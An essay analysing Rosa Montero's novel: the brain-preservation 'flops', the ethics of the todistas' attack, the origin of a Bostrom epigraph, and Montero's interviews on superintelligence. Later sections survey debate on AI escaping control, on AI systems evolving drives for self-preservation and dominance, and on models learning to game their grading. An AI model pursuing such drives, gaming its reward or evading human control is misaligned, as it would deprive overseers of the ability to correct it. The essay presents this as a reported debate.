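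Montero describes the warehouse through the thief's eyes. Straight rows of metal tubes come down from a ceiling too high to see, and at about face height each one widens into a glass tank a metre tall. A glowing yellowish liquid in the tanks gives the place most of its light. In each tank a brain floats like a yolk in egg white, pink and shiny, with wires so thin that he misses them at first. He knows that flops are connected to quantum computers, but not what the computers do for them. He assumes they do very little, and cannot see why anyone would want to spend eternity in a glass pot, unable to see or smell anything.

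According to the thief, strict laws reserve the procedure for people with terminal illnesses "and things like that". It is also very expensive, and he guesses that a month's maintenance costs more than he has scraped together in his whole life. Under the law as he describes it, a techno-human dying of TTT would seem to qualify, since no illness is more reliably terminal, but hardly any techno-human could afford the procedure.

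### Whether the brains are people

The thief remembers the banner only as he is about to put the silicone ball on the console. When he places the ball, the tanks open at the bottom with a noise like hundreds of corks popping. Some of the brains fall to the floor and others hang from their wires. After a short silence, a shriek begins at the edge of hearing, so piercing that he covers his ears. The narrator calls it the brains' "grito de agonía".

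*Agonía* is a stronger word than the English "agony", because in Spanish it mainly means the last struggle before death. Montero uses it again a few lines later for the thief's own death, which suggests that the brains are dying just as he is. But the narration stays so close to the thief's point of view that the phrase may only describe how the noise sounded to him. A brain has no lungs or vocal cords, so some part of the equipment would have to be producing the sound. I think most readers will still believe they have witnessed a massacre.

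The thief is inconsistent about whether the brains are still conscious. He calls them "things" and a disgusting mass, and wonders what their faces and lives had been like, as if those lives were over. But he also finds the prospect of an eternity in a tank dreary, which it would be only if somebody were there to experience it. He is soon in a similar state. As the paralysis spreads, he tries to call for help but cannot move his mouth, and for a few moments he is conscious in a body that no longer responds.

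Other descriptions of the attack make it sound more like damage to property. The publisher describes an attack on Eternal's premises. Cosculluela refers to the brains' "owners" in Heraldo de Aragón, and in *La furia de vivir* she describes a treatment that preserves the brain after death. If the customers were already dead, the thief destroyed expensive remains and was the only person to die that night, but he killed hundreds of people in a few seconds if they were still alive. The chapter favours the view that they were alive, since it calls flopping a form of immortality and describes it as offered to people who are dying rather than dead.

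A flop also has a better claim to be the original customer than the squirrel has to be Bruna. On a psychological view of identity, a brain that still thinks and remembers is the same person as before. Many people who care about bodily continuity would agree, because the brain is part of the old body. A strict animalist might object that a brain on its own is not an organism. All of this depends on whether the brains in the tanks are still thinking, and the cry is the chapter's only evidence that they are.

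### All or none

Nobody in the first chapter argues for the slogan on the banner, so readers have to supply the todistas' case themselves. The todistas might argue that a society should not let anyone buy survival unless it offers survival to everyone. In Montero's world the rich already buy clean air, but until now they have died like everyone else. If they can escape death too, their fortunes and positions may never change hands, and the people who decide what medicine to fund will no longer share the fate of those who go without it. The powerful are also unlikely to pay for a universal service while they have a private one.

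This is a reasonable argument for banning new flops or taxing them heavily, but a much worse one for emptying the tanks. Emptying them faces what philosophers call the "levelling-down objection", which is that making some people worse off can produce equality without benefiting anyone. The attack doesn't extend any poor patient's life. Nobody would smash a hospital's only dialysis machine because it can't treat everyone, and it is hard to see why it should matter that these patients paid for their places. A todista could answer that the attack is a threat meant to force the authorities to provide for everyone, but in that case the todistas are using several hundred sick people as hostages and have already killed them.

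Máster's aim is flopping on demand, at least as the thief understands it. This would abolish the rule about terminal illness, but unless somebody also dealt with the price, it would mainly benefit rich people in good health.

The slogan ought to attract someone like the thief, who is poor and could never afford a tank, but he would not want one even if it were free. The argument from fairness can still hold, because fairness concerns what people are allowed to choose rather than what they would choose. The thief's ambition to be "the Máster of Másteres" is a bigger problem for the todistas, since someone who values a thing because others lack it has no reason to want it shared.

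### Minerva and the superintelligence

The reviews and the publisher's text are a better guide to the theme of the later chapters than to their plot. Bruna and Lizard come into conflict with the interests of Minerva, the dominant AI company. Cosculluela thinks the novel is mainly about the headlong advance of AI, which nobody can stop or control, and what it may do to governments, the economy and finally the human species. She also thinks the book raises the need for ethical regulation.

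The publisher's cover text is more specific about the danger. It describes the novel as being about how recklessly "we" are developing an unknown superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. This would be an absolute power that we may be unable to control, and it could become "a definitive and brutal weapon". The present tense suggests that the warning is addressed to readers in 2025 as much as to anyone in 2111. The warning also combines two different fears, that somebody will use the AI as a weapon and that nobody will be able to control it. Montero combines them in her interviews as well.

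### Where the Bostrom epigraph comes from

The epigraph attributed to Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), reads "Creating something smarter than you is a basic evolutionary error" in the English digest of Marne's review.

The sentence is probably not Bostrom's. In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), a widely read post on the blog Wait But Why, Tim Urban writes that Bostrom worries that "creating something smarter than you is a basic Darwinian error". Urban is summarising Bostrom, without quotation marks, and his footnote refers to the fable at the start of Bostrom's book. Most likely, somebody later mistook the summary for a quotation, and "Darwinian" became "evolutionary" in translation. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) corrected details in Urban's two posts but did not comment on this sentence.

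In the fable, which Oxford University Press reprinted as Bostrom's *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014), some sparrows imagine how easy life would be if an owl helped them build nests and look after their old and young. One asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the others decide to find an egg and worry about taming later. Their mistake is to do things in the wrong order. Bostrom leaves open whether they could have tamed the owl if they had tried first, while the epigraph condemns the whole project.

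Still, the epigraph is not a bad guide to what worries him. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes his fears as evolutionary in their simplest form: a smarter competitor might outmatch humanity, much as humans have outmatched gorillas. (The owl is also the bird of the goddess Minerva. This may be a coincidence, since Minerva is an obvious name for a company that sells intelligence.)

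Scholars disagree about whether evolution supports the warning. Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that developers choose which systems to keep, so the process is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild, and it could favour docility. They accept that AI would be a grave danger if it went "feral" and began to reproduce without supervision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published an argument that does not depend on such drives. Builders kill whole colonies of ants without hating them, because builders are more powerful and want different things, and a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could treat us the same way.

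### What Montero says in her own voice

Montero also uses the ants. Her fullest statement on AI is her January 2025 interview with elDiario.es, which the Brazilian institute IHU republished in a rough Portuguese translation. In it, she told Garcia Higueras that AI does a lot of good, for instance in medicine, but poses serious problems at three levels.

Montero worries least about the loss of jobs, because new kinds of work appeared after the Industrial Revolution and she expects the same again. Her next concern is manipulation. She said AI "enters our heads" and changes our relationship with reality, and cited a study in which 300,000 speakers around the world had picked up words from ChatGPT without noticing. This is weak evidence, since people have long picked up words from newspapers and television. Her other examples are more worrying. An algorithm could study a person's fears and weaknesses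 and compose a message for that person alone, or somebody could alter records and delete the originals, so that nobody could prove what had happened.

Montero calls the third level the real danger. She cited Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won the Nobel Prize in physics, for the view that creating a superior intelligence could end humanity. She said there is no way to control such an intelligence. She doesn't imagine it as a villain like Fu Manchu, but as something to which we would be what ants are to us. Ants don't know what a human being is and cannot make us respect an anthill.

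Garcia Higueras asked whether the people developing AI take all this into account. Montero said no. She said they are racing for profit, with the winner becoming "owner of the world", and for discovery, which makes scientists forget the consequences. She added that human beings are arrogant and still children emotionally, and are handling bombs without knowing what they are doing.

Her remedies mostly concern manipulation. She wants laws, without which she thinks AI will be disastrous for the truth, and she supports the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste's campaign to add rights of the mind to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such rights would protect people's will and their picture of the world from tampering. They would do little about a superintelligence that nobody could control, because a law only works on those who can be made to obey it. To deal with the third level, the law would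 have to apply to the companies before they built a superintelligence.

She has since become blunter. In July 2025 she presented the novel at Semana Negra, a literary festival in Gijón, and the Catalan newspaper Ara reported that she said AI could wipe out humanity. In September 2026 she told the Uruguayan newspaper Primera Hora that she was less afraid of what AI would do to writers than of people losing all control over their lives. She said that five technology companies were taking over communication, defence, health, education and transport from Western governments, and that if OpenAI's Sam Altman succeeded in producing a superintelligence, it could finish us off at any moment.

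Diéguez (2026), in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, would accept only Montero's warning about the owners of AI. He thinks the real danger is the elite that controls AI, and that this elite stirs up fear of an apocalypse to avoid regulation. Montero fears both the owners and the machine. Her fears are consistent if she means them as alternatives, or as stages in which a few companies take control of everything and then lose control of what they have built. But in the elDiario.es interview she said both that the winner of the race would own the world and that nobody could control the superintelligence. If the second claim is right, the winner will not own the world for long.

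### Ants that build people

Montero is right that a superintelligence could harm us without hating us, but her conclusion that we could not control it is weakly supported. If ants had designed our brains, tested early versions and kept the ones that were careful around anthills, we might treat ants very differently. A more intelligent being can also care about simpler creatures. Bruna is devoted to Melba, the polar bear, who can do nothing for her, though this example is only partly reassuring because the other polar bears died out.

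So the question is whether the makers can instil that kind of care and check that it worked. Muehlhauser thought in 2015 that safety would probably have to be part of the design from the beginning, because most early designs could not be made safe afterwards, though he noted that others disagreed. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries more specifically that training can reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they may learn to game the grading. This is also a problem for Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding, since a breeder who can see only the score may end up selecting for cheating. These are strong reasons to doubt that developers have the problem under control, but neither they nor Montero's ants show that it can't be solved.

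Her timescale has changed a good deal. In the Portuguese text of the 2025 interview, she expects a superior intelligence "daqui a 50 anos" (in fifty years' time). The Spanish may have been "de aquí a 50 años", which can also mean "within fifty years". Either way, the figure resembles expert opinion of a decade earlier, when Urban's post put the median expectation for superintelligence at about 2060.

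Some people in the field now fear a much earlier date. *Podría matarnos a todos antes de que termine la década* (Parolari, 2026) is about Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and left the industry because he thinks AI could kill everyone before 2030. *¿Hay riesgo de que la superinteligencia escape al control humano?* (Fernández, 2026) reports Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's warning that automating AI development could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and that this would be hard to control.

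Others are less pessimistic. In *Llevamos años oyendo que una superinteligencia podría matarnos a todos*, Pastor (2026) insists that saying a superintelligence could kill us is very different from saying that it will. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are wrong to predict extinction but right about the challenge of advanced AI systems with goals of their own. He says so in an endorsement on Planeta de Libros' *Si alguien la crea todos moriremos*, the Spanish edition of their book.

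In September 2026, Montero said that Altman was about to release a superintelligence, which put her much closer to Coxon's timescale than to the fifty years she had mentioned in 2025. She remains more cheerful than this prediction suggests, and when asked about hope, she told Garcia Higueras that the world is going to end, "but not today".
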